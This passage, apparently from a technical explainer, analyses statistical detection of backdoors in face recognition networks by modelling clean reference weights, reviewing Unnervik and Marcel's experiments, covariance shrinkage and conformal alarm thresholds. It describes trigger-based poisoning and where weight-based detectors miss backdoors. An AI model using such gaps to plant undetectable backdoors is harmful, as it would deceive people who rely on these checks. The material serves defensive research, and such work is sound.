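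Suppose each vector in the example has a second entry, unrelated to the first, that stays close to 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across all vectors and runs. Its variance of 0.01 is less than 0.3% of the new total variance, so PCA discards it. Suppose a backdoor then leaves the first entries at 1.1, 0.9 and 5.1 but raises the second entry of the last vector from 3 to 4. That increase is ten times the entry's standard deviation in the clean networks, but the log-likelihood is still −0.21.

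The defender can repair this by also scoring the residual, the part of each vector that PCA throws away:

r = (x − m) − VVᵀ(x − m)

If each discarded direction has a variance of about s² in the clean networks, she can treat these directions as Gaussian too. This adds −|r|²/(2s²) and a constant to the log density. In the example, the altered vector's residual r has length 1 and s is 0.1, so the residual would lower the log-likelihood by 50.

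Anomaly detection often uses residuals. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes PCA as the default baseline among methods that score an example by how badly a model reconstructs it. A biometric detector in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) looks for fake input such as a mask. It uses both the PCA features and the variation that PCA leaves unexplained, and it rescales the directions in which genuine samples vary little so that an unusual shift there stands out.

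Some theory supports preferring low-variance directions. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, considered two correlated measurements and proved that if only one of their means changes, the direction of least variance is always the more sensitive. For example, if both measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, raising one mean by 1 produces a shift of about 0.5 standard deviations along the high-variance direction and 2.2 along the low-variance one. If both means rise equally, however, the whole shift lies along the high-variance direction. In Tveten's simulations with 20 and 100 measurements, low-variance directions were also more sensitive on average, but the results differed widely from case to case. A backdoor that changes a few entries of a vector would resemble the case where only one mean changes, but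 one that moves many correlated entries together might not.

Experiments on image classifiers give mixed evidence about how a component's variance relates to its usefulness for detecting anomalies. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) applied PCA to the final features of a classifier. The first 9 components were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, while the remaining 503 gave only 20.5%. Yet unfamiliar and manipulated images varied more than normal ones even along components that explained little variance. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) found no connection between a component's variance and its usefulness for detecting anomalies, and some components made detection worse. Replacing the largest components with the smallest would therefore be a poor remedy. A defender who doesn't know which directions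 a backdoor will affect does better to score both the kept components and the residual.

In a later experiment, the detector did little better than chance on the embedding layer, and Unnervik wonders whether PCA removed the dimensions in which outliers occur. PCA is probably not the whole explanation, because it discarded only 41 of the 512 directions for the columns in that experiment, compared with 436 in the first experiments, where detection was perfect. The 41 discarded directions could still have contained the signal, and scoring their residual would test this with little computation.

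When all the reference networks start from the same checkpoint, the defender could also subtract each vector's average over the reference runs before applying PCA. The components would then describe variation between runs instead of differences between vectors. But PCA would keep the directions in which clean runs vary most, where a backdoor is hardest to distinguish from noise, so she would still need the residual.

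### What the sum over vectors leaves out

The mixture treats a layer as an unordered set of vectors, so it doesn't track which vector moved where. The score measures whether each vector is near some cluster, but not whether every cluster has its usual share of vectors. For example, a suspect with the weights 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 has no weight near 5, although the third weight in both reference networks was near 5. Its log-likelihood is still 0.61, higher than the clean network's −0.21, because all three weights lie close to the cluster at 1.

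If the runs share a checkpoint, so that neurons mostly keep their places, the defender could instead fit a separate Gaussian to each position and add up

ln N(z₁ | μ₁, S₁) + ln N(z₂ | μ₂, S₂) + … + ln N(z_C | μ_C, S_C)

The suspect's third weight would then be 20 standard deviations from its own mean of 5, which lowers the log-likelihood by 200. Unnervik and Marcel's mixture with one cluster per vector is close to this model, but it lacks labels matching each vector to its cluster. Ordinary poisoning during fine-tuning probably moves vectors too little for the difference to matter. The difference would matter more if someone had rearranged or edited the weights directly.

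The sum also assumes that the vectors of a network vary independently. In the small example, the first two weights add up to 2.0 in both reference networks, so when one is high the other is low. A suspect with 1.2, 1.2 and 5.2 breaks this pattern, but its log-likelihood is −1.34, the same as that of the two reference networks. The sum would not detect a backdoor that only changed how vectors vary together.

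Dependence can cause false alarms too. Suppose a layer has 1,792 vectors with one entry each, and a clean training run happens to shift all of them by half a standard deviation in the same direction. The sum counts this one shift 1,792 times, and the log-likelihood falls by about 1,792 × 0.5²/2 = 224. If the vectors were independent, the log-likelihood's standard deviation between clean networks would be only about 30, so a threshold that assumes independence would flag this clean network. A defender should therefore set her threshold using the scores of actual clean networks rather than a theoretical distribution that assumes independence.

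Adding up the vectors' scores can also hide one very unusual vector among many ordinary ones. Unnervik expects a backdoor to affect only a few vectors, and an appendix to the thesis plots each vector's score separately. In the later experiment, however, even these plots showed few outliers for the backdoored networks.

### The shape of the clusters

The covariance matrices Sᵢ determine which deviations count as large. A full covariance matrix lets a cluster stretch in any direction. A diagonal one gives each coordinate its own variance but assumes that the coordinates are uncorrelated within a cluster. PCA makes the coordinates uncorrelated across the whole pool, but not necessarily within each cluster.

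Using a diagonal covariance matrix instead of the full one can make a very unusual vector look ordinary. Suppose two coordinates of a cluster each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a suspect's vector deviates from the mean by +1 in one and −1 in the other. Its Mahalanobis distance is 4.5 with the full matrix but only 1.4 with the diagonal one.

Estimating a full covariance matrix takes much more data. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, note that the determinant of a covariance matrix is zero unless there are more points than dimensions. With 18 reference networks and one cluster per vector, a cluster contains about 18 vectors of 76 entries. Its full covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed without one.

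Neither the paper nor the thesis specifies the type of covariance, but a plot of AIC and BIC in the thesis rules out a full matrix for each cluster. The two criteria differ by k(ln n − 2), where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points, so the gap between their curves gives a rough estimate of k. For the columns, 1,792 clusters with full covariance matrices would put the curves about 45 million apart, but the plot's vertical axis covers only about 5 million. Diagonal matrices would put them about 2.3 million apart, which is consistent with the plot, as is a single matrix shared by all the clusters. In either case, the mixture cannot have captured a separate pattern of correlations for each cluster.

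The paper and the thesis also don't mention regularization, the usual safeguard against clusters that shrink too far. In the small example, expectation maximization could shrink a cluster onto the two weights that equal exactly 0.8. Its variance would approach zero and its density would grow without limit, so the likelihood would be very high even though the cluster described nothing useful. Software usually prevents this by adding a small constant to every variance, which is 0.000001 by default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

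That constant is negligible for most data, but it may not be for fine-tuned weights, which may differ very little between runs. If a cluster's true variance in some direction is 0.00000001, adding the default constant makes the fitted variance 101 times larger. A vector ten standard deviations from the mean then appears to be about one away. A defender can avoid this by rescaling the weights before the fit or choosing a smaller constant, but she first has to check how much the clean weights vary.

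### When a reference run goes wrong

A single bad example, such as a reference run in which training failed, can distort means and covariances. Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example of five measurements of a length, all close to 6.3. When a misplaced decimal point turns one of them into 63.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.035 to 25.41. The error also raises the mean, so the wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from it, and a rule that flags anything beyond 2.5 misses it. The same value is more than 1,200 units from the median when the unit is a measure of spread that is also based on medians.

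In a mixture, vectors from a failed run may also form their own clusters, which would make a suspect network with similarly odd weights look normal. To check for this, the defender can leave out each reference network in turn, fit the mixture to the others, and score the one she left out. If a reference network scores far worse than the rest, she needs to find out why before using it to judge other networks.

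## What did the experiments on face recognition networks find?

In their first experiment, Unnervik and Marcel separated every backdoored network from every clean one. When Unnervik later trained more layers with a different loss function, the method did little better than guessing on most of them. The most likely reason is that clean networks differed far more from one another in the second experiment.

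### The first experiment

Unnervik and Marcel used FaceNet, a face recognition network with about 24 million weights, and CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. Every run, clean or poisoned, started from the same weights, pretrained on CASIA-WebFace, and continued training on a new random 70% of the images. Training could change only the linear layer that produces the embedding (`last_linear` in the code), which holds less than 4% of the network's weights, and the batch normalization layer after it (`last_bn`).

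The researchers trained 30 clean networks, using 18 to fit the distribution and 12 for testing. They also trained 22 backdoored networks, each with a randomly chosen impostor and victim. Eleven of these differed mainly in the trigger, which could be a small eyebrow, a large flower, a small white square or a large checkerboard. The other 11 differed mainly in the trigger's position.

With the settings given earlier (76 components and 1,792 clusters for the columns, 297 components and 512 clusters for the rows), the AUC was 1.0 for both rows and columns on both sets of backdoored networks. For the columns, 1,000 clusters worked equally well, so the result did not depend on the exact number.

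All 22 backdoored networks scored as more anomalous than all 12 clean ones. If the scores had nothing to do with backdoors, this would happen by chance about once in 548 million experiments.

However, 12 clean networks are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 22% of clean networks has a 5% chance of flagging none of the 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). So even if the detector had raised no false alarms at a threshold fixed beforehand, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. By the same calculation, the miss rate could be as high as 13% even if the detector had caught all 22 backdoors. Unnervik and Marcel did not fix a threshold beforehand, because that would have meant dividing their few networks into three groups instead of two.

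The four perfect scores are also not independent, because all of them use the same 12 clean networks, and the rows and columns contain the same weights.

### Why there was one cluster per vector

The best fit had one cluster per vector probably because the shared starting weights kept the 18 versions of each vector close together. The starting network had already learned to recognize the people in CASIA-WebFace, so clean training needed to change the weights only slightly. A poisoned run also had to learn the backdoor, and it could do so only by changing the two trainable layers.

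The PCA results put a rough upper limit on the run-to-run variation. For the columns, PCA discarded 436 of 512 directions, which held at most 5% of the variance. If run-to-run variation were spread evenly over all 512 directions, 85% of it would lie in the discarded ones, so it could make up at most about 6% of the total variance. The limit is the same for the rows.

Unnervik also plotted the columns of ten clean and ten backdoored networks with t-SNE, a technique that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and mostly keeps neighbours together. The map showed many small clumps, and in some of them the backdoored networks' columns were separate from the clean ones. He cautions that t-SNE does not preserve distances, and the detector separated the networks better than the map did.

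### What else could have separated the two groups

In the poisoned runs, but not the clean ones, Unnervik and Marcel gave errors on the impostor's and the victim's images more weight in the loss. They did this because an average person has about 33 images in the training set, so the poisoned copies would make up only about one in ten thousand training images. But this extra weight can shift the embedding layer even without a trigger.

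Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions whether the clean runs also gave two people extra weight. If they didn't, the detector may have relied partly on the effects of that weighting. This should be easy to check. Idiap, the Swiss research institute where both men worked, released the *Backdoored Face-Networks (BFN) dataset*, which contains the clean and backdoored networks and configuration files for repeating the training.

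The backdoored FaceNet networks may also have trained for longer than the clean ones, which would have given their weights more time to move away from their starting values. The descriptions of that experiment don't give the number of passes through the data for either group, but Unnervik remarks that backdoors make training on large face datasets take significantly longer. In a separate experiment, he planted a backdoor in a network that uses three-dimensional camera data to check whether a face is real or a fake, such as a printed photograph. The backdoored network trained for nine passes and the clean one for three, and both reached over 99% accuracy on clean samples.

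Neither publication reports success rates for the 22 backdoors, so it is also unclear how well they worked. Unnervik later tried the same four kinds of trigger, counting an attempt as successful if it reached 80% on all four of his measures. Eleven of 20 attempts succeeded: all seven with the flower, three of five with the checkerboard, one of five with the square and none of three with the eyebrow. Failed attempts often damage recognition of the impostor or the victim, which may make a network easier to detect than one with a well-made backdoor. Idiap's released files include validation scores, which could show how many of the 22 were damaged.

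A better set of clean controls would address most of these doubts. Some clean networks could train for as long as the poisoned ones, with extra weight on two random people. Others could train on photographs that contain the checkerboard but keep their correct labels. If the detector classified all of these as clean and still flagged the backdoored networks, the backdoor would be the best explanation. Without such controls, the AUC of 1.0 shows only that the method can distinguish the clean training procedure from the one meant to plant a backdoor.

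A real defender would also have to allow for more variation between training runs than the experiment included. The clean runs differed in their random seeds and their share of the images, but neither publication describes deliberately changing the learning rate or the augmentation. It is therefore unknown how often the detector would flag an honest supplier who used a slightly different training recipe.

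### Finding the layer to test

Unnervik and Marcel tested a layer that they knew the poisoned runs had changed, an advantage that a real defender wouldn't have.

In the small fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier, Unnervik tried to narrow the search. He trained VGGFace and the smaller LightCNN on a set of clean photographs and saved their weights. Then he continued training each one on the same photographs plus poisoned copies, in which a single pixel near the centre was brighter. For each filter in a layer, he added up the absolute changes in its weights and divided by their original size:

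λ = Σ |θ_b − θ_c| / Σ |θ_c|

Here θ_c are the weights before poisoning and θ_b are the weights after. A λ of 0.1 means that the weights changed by 10% of their original size.

The layer that changed most was close to the output in both networks, with an average λ of roughly 0.8 in VGGFace and 0.25 in LightCNN, judging by the scales of Unnervik's plots. He took this as a reason to examine the layer that produces the embedding. The evidence is thin because it lacks a clean comparison and he poisoned only one network of each type. He also notes that his usual attacks mix clean and poisoned images from the start, instead of adding the poison after clean training.

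In the first experiment, comparing the suspect network directly with the starting checkpoint would have shown a defender which two layers had been trained. The comparison would help much less if the supplier had fine-tuned the whole network.

### The second experiment

Unnervik then made the task harder by also fine-tuning FaceNet's last convolutional layer and replacing the ordinary classification loss with ArcFace, a loss function common in face recognition. For each person, ArcFace learns a list of 512 numbers called a centre, and it trains the network so that each embedding of that person's face points in nearly the same direction as the centre. The centres form an extra layer, the ArcFace head, which the user normally discards after training.

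This time he trained 193 clean networks, fitting the distributions to 135 of them and testing on the other 58. He also trained 60 networks on poisoned data and kept the 18 that reached 80% on all three measures: accuracy on clean data, success of the trigger, and recognition of the impostor without the trigger. Eleven of the 18 used the checkerboard trigger and seven used the white square.

| Layer | Vectors | Numbers per vector after PCA | Clusters | AUC |
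|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | filters | 330 | 256 | 0.78 |
| Embedding layer | columns | 471 (from 512) | 256 | 0.55 |
| Embedding layer | rows | 1,554 (from 1,792) | 16 | 0.57 |
| ArcFace head | columns | 396 (from 10,575) | 128 | 0.63 |
| ArcFace head | rows | 466 (from 512) | 2,048 | 0.45 |

With 18 backdoored and 58 clean networks, a detector that guessed at random would get an AUC between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of experiments. Only the convolutional layer's AUC is clearly outside that range, and Unnervik calls even that layer's performance mediocre. The embedding layer, which had given perfect results in the first experiment, was close to chance, even though this experiment used 135 reference networks instead of 18.

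The result for the rows of the ArcFace head is hard to interpret. The head has one row for each of the 10,575 people, and the fit was still improving at 2,048 clusters when Unnervik ran out of computing power. A defender couldn't normally test this layer, because suppliers rarely include it.

Scoring each vector separately didn't reveal the backdoors either. The scores covered similar ranges in the reference networks, the clean test networks and the backdoored ones.

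### Why detection became harder

Unnervik suggests that the backdoor's effect spreads out when training can change more layers, leaving less of it in each. He gives the same reason for the smaller number of clusters in the embedding layer. This spreading may well explain part of the weaker detection, but it doesn't fit the cluster counts. If each layer changed less, its vectors would stay closer to their shared starting values, and one cluster per vector should fit even better. He tried 512 clusters for the rows, one per row, but 16 fitted better.

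The clean networks seem to have become less alike instead. This time PCA discarded only 41 of the 512 column directions, so the variance was spread almost evenly. By the same calculation as before, evenly spread run-to-run variation could make up as much as 62% of the total, compared with at most 6% in the first experiment. The 62% is an upper limit, and some of the change may have been common to all the runs, but the result is consistent with the loss of the separate clusters.

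ArcFace may have caused this drift, because it depends only on the angles between embeddings and centres. For example, the angle between a simplified embedding (1, 0) and a centre (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine is still 0.8. If a network's embeddings and centres all turn together, it recognizes people exactly as before, but its weights are different.

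In training code that Idiap published with a later paper by the same group, the centres start as random numbers. If the second experiment also started them at random, with a new seed for each run, each run pulled the embeddings towards centres that pointed in different directions from those in the other runs. In the first experiment, the centres would have been the same in every run if, as the description implies, the final classification layer stayed fixed at its pretrained values.

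The figures for the ArcFace head support this explanation. Turning the centres mixes the head's 512 columns together, but the mixed columns still lie within the same 512 directions. The 135 reference networks together have 69,120 columns of 10,575 numbers each, yet 396 directions accounted for 95% of their variance, so the networks had learned much the same arrangement of centres. If the individual columns had also matched from run to run, 512 clusters should have fitted best, but 128 did. Unnervik instead suggests that the 396 directions reflect an embedding with more numbers than are needed to distinguish 10,575 people.

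A rotation turns every row of the embedding layer into a mixture of all the old rows, so sorting the neurons or putting them in a different order can't undo it. But it can be calculated. Suppose the defender gives the same photographs to two networks and collects their embeddings, one per row, in the matrices E₁ and E₂. She then computes the singular value decomposition

E₁ᵀE₂ = UΣVᵀ

where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and Σ is diagonal. Multiplying E₁ by UVᵀ turns the first network's embeddings as close as possible to the second's. Unnervik gives this solution, with a correction that rules out reflections, in an appendix, where he uses it to compare embeddings. The defender could apply the same rotation to the weights of the embedding layer, once she had folded the batch normalization into them, and only then fit her distribution. He didn't try this, and it would be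 a cheap test of whether rotation was the problem.

This problem would have affected the convolutional layer less. Its inputs came from layers that never changed, so they represented the same features in every run, and the embedding layer after it could absorb any rotation. This may be why the convolutional layer gave the best AUC. It has 1,792 filters, but 256 clusters fitted its clean weights better than 2,048 did, so those weights still varied between runs.

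The cause is unclear because the two experiments differ in several ways. Unnervik changed the loss function and the number of trained layers, and removed the failed backdoors. He may also have changed the weighting. In his other ArcFace runs, each image of a person with N training images had a weight of 1/N, with the poisoned copies counted among the victim's images, so each person had the same total weight in clean and poisoned runs. If the second experiment used this scheme, it removed a difference that may have helped the detector in the first. Training only the embedding layer with ArcFace, and training all the layers with the original loss, would help separate these explanations.

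### Later work

In the thesis, Unnervik concludes that the method works in "constrained and limited setups" and has proven difficult to scale up. He and Marcel suggested training the reference networks on a different dataset for the same task, so that the defender wouldn't need the original data. They also expected the method to catch attacks that strengthen one chosen neuron, because these should produce larger outliers. Neither publication tests these ideas.

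No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. The closest follow-up is by the same group, and it uses a detector called model pairing instead of comparing weights. The code Unnervik released for it builds on the 2022 training code. In model pairing, two face recognition networks process the same photograph, and a linear layer maps one network's embedding into the other's embedding space. A large difference between the two embeddings then suggests that somebody has activated a backdoor.

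Unnervik tested the pairs at a threshold that rejected 1% of clean photographs. The pairs missed 22% of poisoned photographs on average, and between 0.6% and 49% depending on the networks and the trigger. Model pairing doesn't require clean reference networks or access to the weights, and it can work even if both networks have backdoors, as long as the backdoors differ. However, it can detect a backdoor only when somebody triggers the backdoor, so it can't be used to show that a network is clean before deployment.

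## How many clean runs are needed, and where should the alarm threshold lie?

Unnervik and Marcel expected more reference networks to give a better estimate of normal weights, but they thought the minimum number was difficult to specify and might differ from case to case. The defender needs some clean networks to fit the distribution and others to find out how high an ordinary clean network scores under it. A few dozen runs may be enough for the fit, but setting a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate takes about a hundred more.

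### Counting networks instead of vectors

The 32,256 vectors from the 18 reference networks are not independent observations, because a chance event in one training run can affect many of that run's vectors.

Suppose each vector is a single number, and the deviations of any two vectors in the same network have a correlation of ρ. An average over C vectors from each of M networks is then only as precise as an average over

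n_eff = MC / (1 + (C − 1)ρ)

independent vectors. For 18 networks with 1,792 vectors each, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the 32,256 vectors to about 1,700, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to 179. A wider layer barely helps, because n_eff can never exceed M/ρ. Doubling the number of networks doubles it.

Pooling doesn't help estimate a quantity specific to one vector, such as how far the 300th column normally deviates from its average, because each run supplies only one example of that column. The table shows how well a defender can estimate the spread of one weight, assuming the weight's values across runs follow a Gaussian distribution.

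| Reference networks | Typical error in the estimated standard deviation | Average d² of the same weight in a new clean network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 3.00 |
| 10 | 24% | 1.57 |
| 18 | 17% | 1.27 |
| 50 | 10% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 7% | 1.04 |

The squared Mahalanobis distance d² averages exactly 1 over the networks used for the fit, because the fitted variance is the average squared deviation of those same networks. For a new clean network, the average is (n + 1)/(n − 3), where n is the number of reference networks, so a small reference set makes clean networks look more anomalous than they are. Most of this error disappears by about 50 runs.

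### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

Estimating how entries vary together takes more data than estimating how much each entry varies. In the first FaceNet experiment, a full covariance matrix for each cluster would have had no inverse, because 18 points can vary in at most 17 of 76 independent directions once their mean is subtracted. Even a clean network would count as infinitely far from the cluster if it differed from the mean in any of the other 59 directions.

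A full covariance matrix in 76 dimensions has 76 × 77/2 = 2,926 distinct entries. For 1,792 clusters, the matrices, means and proportions together come to about 5.4 million values, while the 32,256 vectors contain only 2.45 million numbers. The documentation page scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models* lists the full matrix and three simpler shapes:

| Covariance | Values to estimate | Assumption |
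|---|---|---|
| Full, one per cluster | 5,381,000 | none about shape |
| Diagonal, one per cluster | 274,000 | coordinates are uncorrelated within a cluster |
| Full, shared by all clusters | 141,000 | every cluster has the same shape and size |
| Spherical, one per cluster | 140,000 | a cluster varies equally in every direction |

A shared covariance matrix can describe correlations because it pools every vector's deviations from its own cluster's mean, which gives at most 30,464 independent deviations. But it allows the same variation for a vector that hardly moves between clean runs as for one that moves a lot, so the detector could miss a suspicious shift in the stable vector. Using a separate diagonal matrix for each vector accounts for these differences but ignores correlations. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, warn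 that imposing such a structure without knowing that it is true can produce an estimate that barely resembles the real covariance.

Their own remedy is a compromise called shrinkage. They mix the sample covariance matrix S with a sphere that has the same average variance v in every direction:

S* = w · v · I + (1 − w) · S, where w = β² / (α² + β²)

I is the identity matrix, β² is the expected squared error of S, and α² is the squared distance between the true covariance matrix and the sphere. The sphere gets more weight when the sample is noisier. The true matrix is unknown, so Ledoit and Wolf also show how to estimate w from the data. Shrinkage helps because a sample covariance matrix tends to overstate the largest variances and understate the smallest.

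For example, suppose a two-entry vector takes the values (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) in three reference runs. The sample variances are 1 and 0, so a clean network at (0, 0.5) would be infinitely far from their mean. With w = 0.4, the variances become 0.8 and 0.2, and the same network has d² = 0.25/0.2 = 1.25.

Shrinkage can't add information that the runs don't contain. Suppose the true variances in 76 Gaussian dimensions are 0.5 for half the directions and 1.5 for the other half. The best w is about 95% with 18 networks, so the estimate treats all directions as almost alike, and about 24% with 1,000 networks. A more elaborate formula would probably not make up for the small sample. Ledoit and Wolf (2012) explain in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* that this simple kind of shrinkage already captures most of the possible improvement when dimensions greatly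 outnumber observations.

### The chi-squared threshold

If a cluster is Gaussian and the defender knows its mean and covariance exactly, she can calculate a threshold without any more clean networks. The squared Mahalanobis distance d² of a clean vector is then the sum of the squares of B independent standard normal variables, where B is the number of dimensions. It therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with B degrees of freedom, which has mean B and standard deviation √(2B). In 76 dimensions, 99% of clean vectors have a d² below 107.6.

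Pasini and colleagues use this rule in MIST, their detector for backdoored updates. For each class, MIST measures how much the distribution of a layer's outputs changes when a network is fine-tuned. They estimated the mean and a shrunken covariance of these changes from 15 clean pairs of training and fine-tuning runs. They then flagged any update whose d² exceeded the 99.9th percentile of the chi-squared distribution, which gives a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

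With ten classes, that threshold is 29.6. If they had used the ordinary sample covariance from 15 pairs, a new clean update would have exceeded the threshold about 54% of the time, even with Gaussian data, because errors in the estimated mean and covariance inflate the distance. For their road sign dataset with 43 classes, the sample covariance would have had no inverse.

Shrinkage limits this inflation, but d² then no longer follows the chi-squared distribution. Suppose two directions have true variances of 1.9 and 0.1, and shrinkage pulls both estimates to 1. About 2.9% of clean vectors then exceed 9.21, the 99% point for two dimensions, instead of the expected 1%. In the low-variance direction, d² understates shifts, so a shift of 1 counts as one standard deviation when it is really more than three.

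In Pasini and colleagues' tests, MIST flagged none of 40 clean updates, ten on each of four datasets, although false alarms appeared after a second round of clean fine-tuning. The zero count is encouraging, but a detector with a 7% false-alarm rate would also flag none of 40 clean updates about one time in 20, so the result can't confirm a rate of 0.1%.

The chi-squared rule fails much more badly for a whole layer. With 1,792 vectors of 76 entries, the sum of the d² values should average 136,192, with a standard deviation of 522. But if the defender estimates each variance from 18 networks, a new clean network averages 1.27 per entry instead of 1, or about 172,500 in total. This is roughly 70 standard deviations too high, so the rule would flag every new clean network. A threshold based on the scores of the 18 fitted networks would do the same, because those scores average exactly 136,192.

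### Adding up all the vectors or looking for the most extreme one

The choice of score matters as much as the threshold. Unnervik and Marcel's log-likelihood sums evidence from every vector, which can dilute the signal from a backdoor that changes only one vector.

If the clusters are far apart, the defender knows their means and covariances exactly, and the vectors vary independently, then the log-likelihood depends essentially on the sum of the 1,792 squared distances. An alarm threshold that flags 1% of clean networks lies about 1,217 above the average sum. A backdoor that moves one vector by s standard deviations adds s² to the sum on average, so a 50% chance of detection requires a shift of about 35 standard deviations (s² ≈ 1,217).

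The defender could instead use the largest single d² as her score. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole network at 1%, each clean vector can have a probability of only about 0.0000056 of exceeding the threshold, which puts the threshold at 143. The d² of a clean vector averages 76, so the backdoor has to add about 68, which requires a shift of about 8 standard deviations.

The comparison changes when the backdoor moves more vectors:

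| Vectors that move | Shift each needs if the score is the sum | Shift each needs if the score is the largest d² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| All 1,792 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The sum and the maximum are about equally sensitive when some 40 vectors move. The sum is better at detecting a small change spread across the layer, and the maximum is better at detecting a large change in a few places. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) compares analysis of variance, which adds up squares, with a test on the largest of p measurements. To be detected, a rare effect has to be of order p^(1/4) for the sum but only √(2 log p) for the maximum, so the gap between these two thresholds widens as a layer grows.

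A defender who doesn't know how a backdoor will spread can use both scores, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. In this example, that raises the shift in a single vector needed for detection only from 8.2 to 8.4 standard deviations for the maximum, and from 35 to 37 for the sum.

Real clean networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind these figures. A shift common to all the vectors in a run affects the sum most, while one badly estimated cluster, or one odd vector in an otherwise sound network, affects the maximum more. Using the maximum would not have helped in the later FaceNet experiment either, because even the vectors' separate scores didn't distinguish the backdoored networks.

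### Setting the threshold on held-out clean networks

The defender can avoid these distributional assumptions by scoring n clean networks that she did not use for the fit. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a simple way to turn their scores into a decision. With higher scores meaning more anomalous, the conformal p-value of a suspect is

p = (1 + number of held-out clean networks that score at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1)

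She raises an alarm if p is at most the false-alarm rate she wants, say 1%. This works because a clean suspect trained in the same way as the held-out networks is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its chance of scoring above all n of them is 1/(n + 1), however the scores are distributed.

With n held-out clean networks, a suspect's p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). In the earlier example, where the five clean scores were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, a suspect that scores 9 has a p-value of 1/6, or 17%, and so does a suspect that scores 9,000. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires at least 19 held-out networks, and a 1% rate requires at least 99. The 12 held-out networks in the first FaceNet experiment allow a rate no lower than 7.7%, and the 58 in the second allow a rate no lower than 1.7%. Unnervik had 193 clean networks in the second experiment, so fitting to 94 instead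 of 135 would have left enough for a 1% threshold.

The guarantee holds on average over defenders. One defender may have drawn 99 clean networks with unusually low scores, and her threshold will then be too low for every suspect she tests. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate. For 99 networks and a nominal 1%, the probability that the actual rate exceeds x is (1 − x)⁹⁹. Half of defenders would have a rate below 0.7%, but one in 20 would have a rate above 3%. A defender who flags only suspects that score above every held-out network needs 299 held-out networks to be 95% confident that her own rate is at most 1%.

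The defender can use fewer held-out networks if she assumes that their scores are Gaussian. For a 1% false-alarm rate with five held-out networks, the threshold is their mean plus 4.1 times their standard deviation (the factor comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the small sample). In the example, the mean is 4.4 and the standard deviation is 2.3, so the threshold is 13.8. That would catch only the backdoored network that scored 14 and miss the ones that scored 6, 7, 9 and 11. With 12 held-out networks, the factor falls to 2.8. The Gaussian assumption is riskiest in the upper tail, where the defender relies on it but has no data.

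The defender can also use every clean network both to fit the distribution and to set the threshold. She adds the suspect to her M clean networks, then leaves out each of the M + 1 networks in turn, fits the distribution to the others and scores the one she left out. A clean suspect is again equally likely to have any rank, so 99 clean networks in total are enough for a 1% threshold. She has to repeat the PCA and the mixture fit 100 times, but this may take much less compute than training another set of networks.

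If the defender's trusted data was not fully clean, one of the supposedly clean networks might contain a backdoor. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), such contamination usually makes the test too conservative instead of causing false alarms. If one of the 99 held-out networks has a backdoor and outscores the suspect, the suspect's p-value is at least 2/100, so the defender can't flag it at the 1% level.

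More held-out runs don't prevent false alarms on networks from suppliers who trained differently. Suppose 5% of honest suppliers use a setting that none of the reference runs include, and the detector flags all their networks. The overall false-alarm rate will be about 6%, even though the defender chose the threshold to give 1%, and it will stay above 5% however many more networks she trains without that setting.

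### Testing several layers

A defender who doesn't know which layer a backdoor changed has to test several, and each test can raise a false alarm. If she tests five layers at a false-alarm rate of 1% each and their scores are independent, she will flag 4.9% of clean networks. With 20 layers, she will flag 18%.

The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. It works even if the layers' scores are related, but with conformal p-values it requires many held-out networks. For an overall rate of 1%, five layers would each be tested at 0.2%, which requires 499 held-out networks, and 20 layers would require 1,999.

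The defender needs far fewer clean runs if she reduces each network to one number before setting the threshold. For each layer, she can subtract the average clean score and divide by the standard deviation of clean scores, so that a layer with many vectors doesn't dominate. She then takes the largest result over all layers as the network's score. If she computes the averages and standard deviations without the held-out networks, 99 held-out networks are again enough for a 1% false-alarm rate, however many layers she includes. Their scores already reflect any correlation between layers.

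Extra layers still make a backdoor harder to detect. If the layer scores are independent and Gaussian, a backdoor in one of five layers has to shift that layer's score by about 2.9 standard deviations to cross the threshold, compared with 2.3 if the defender knew which layer to check. With 20 layers, the required shift rises to 3.3.

### What the runs cost

Clean runs cost little when only a small layer is fine-tuned. Suppose a run like those in the first FaceNet experiment takes one hour on a rented GPU at $2 an hour. Training 18 networks for the fit and 99 for the threshold then takes 117 hours and costs $234. The defender only needs to store the trained layer from each run, which takes about 3.7 megabytes at ordinary precision, or about 430 megabytes for all 117.

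She can often stop much earlier. To be flagged at 1%, a suspect has to score above all 99 held-out networks, so the first held-out network that scores at least as high settles the matter. If the suspect is clean, there is a 50% chance that this happens with the very first one. The probability that a clean suspect is still ahead after k networks is 1/(k + 1), and the expected number of held-out runs is

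1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/99 ≈ 5.2

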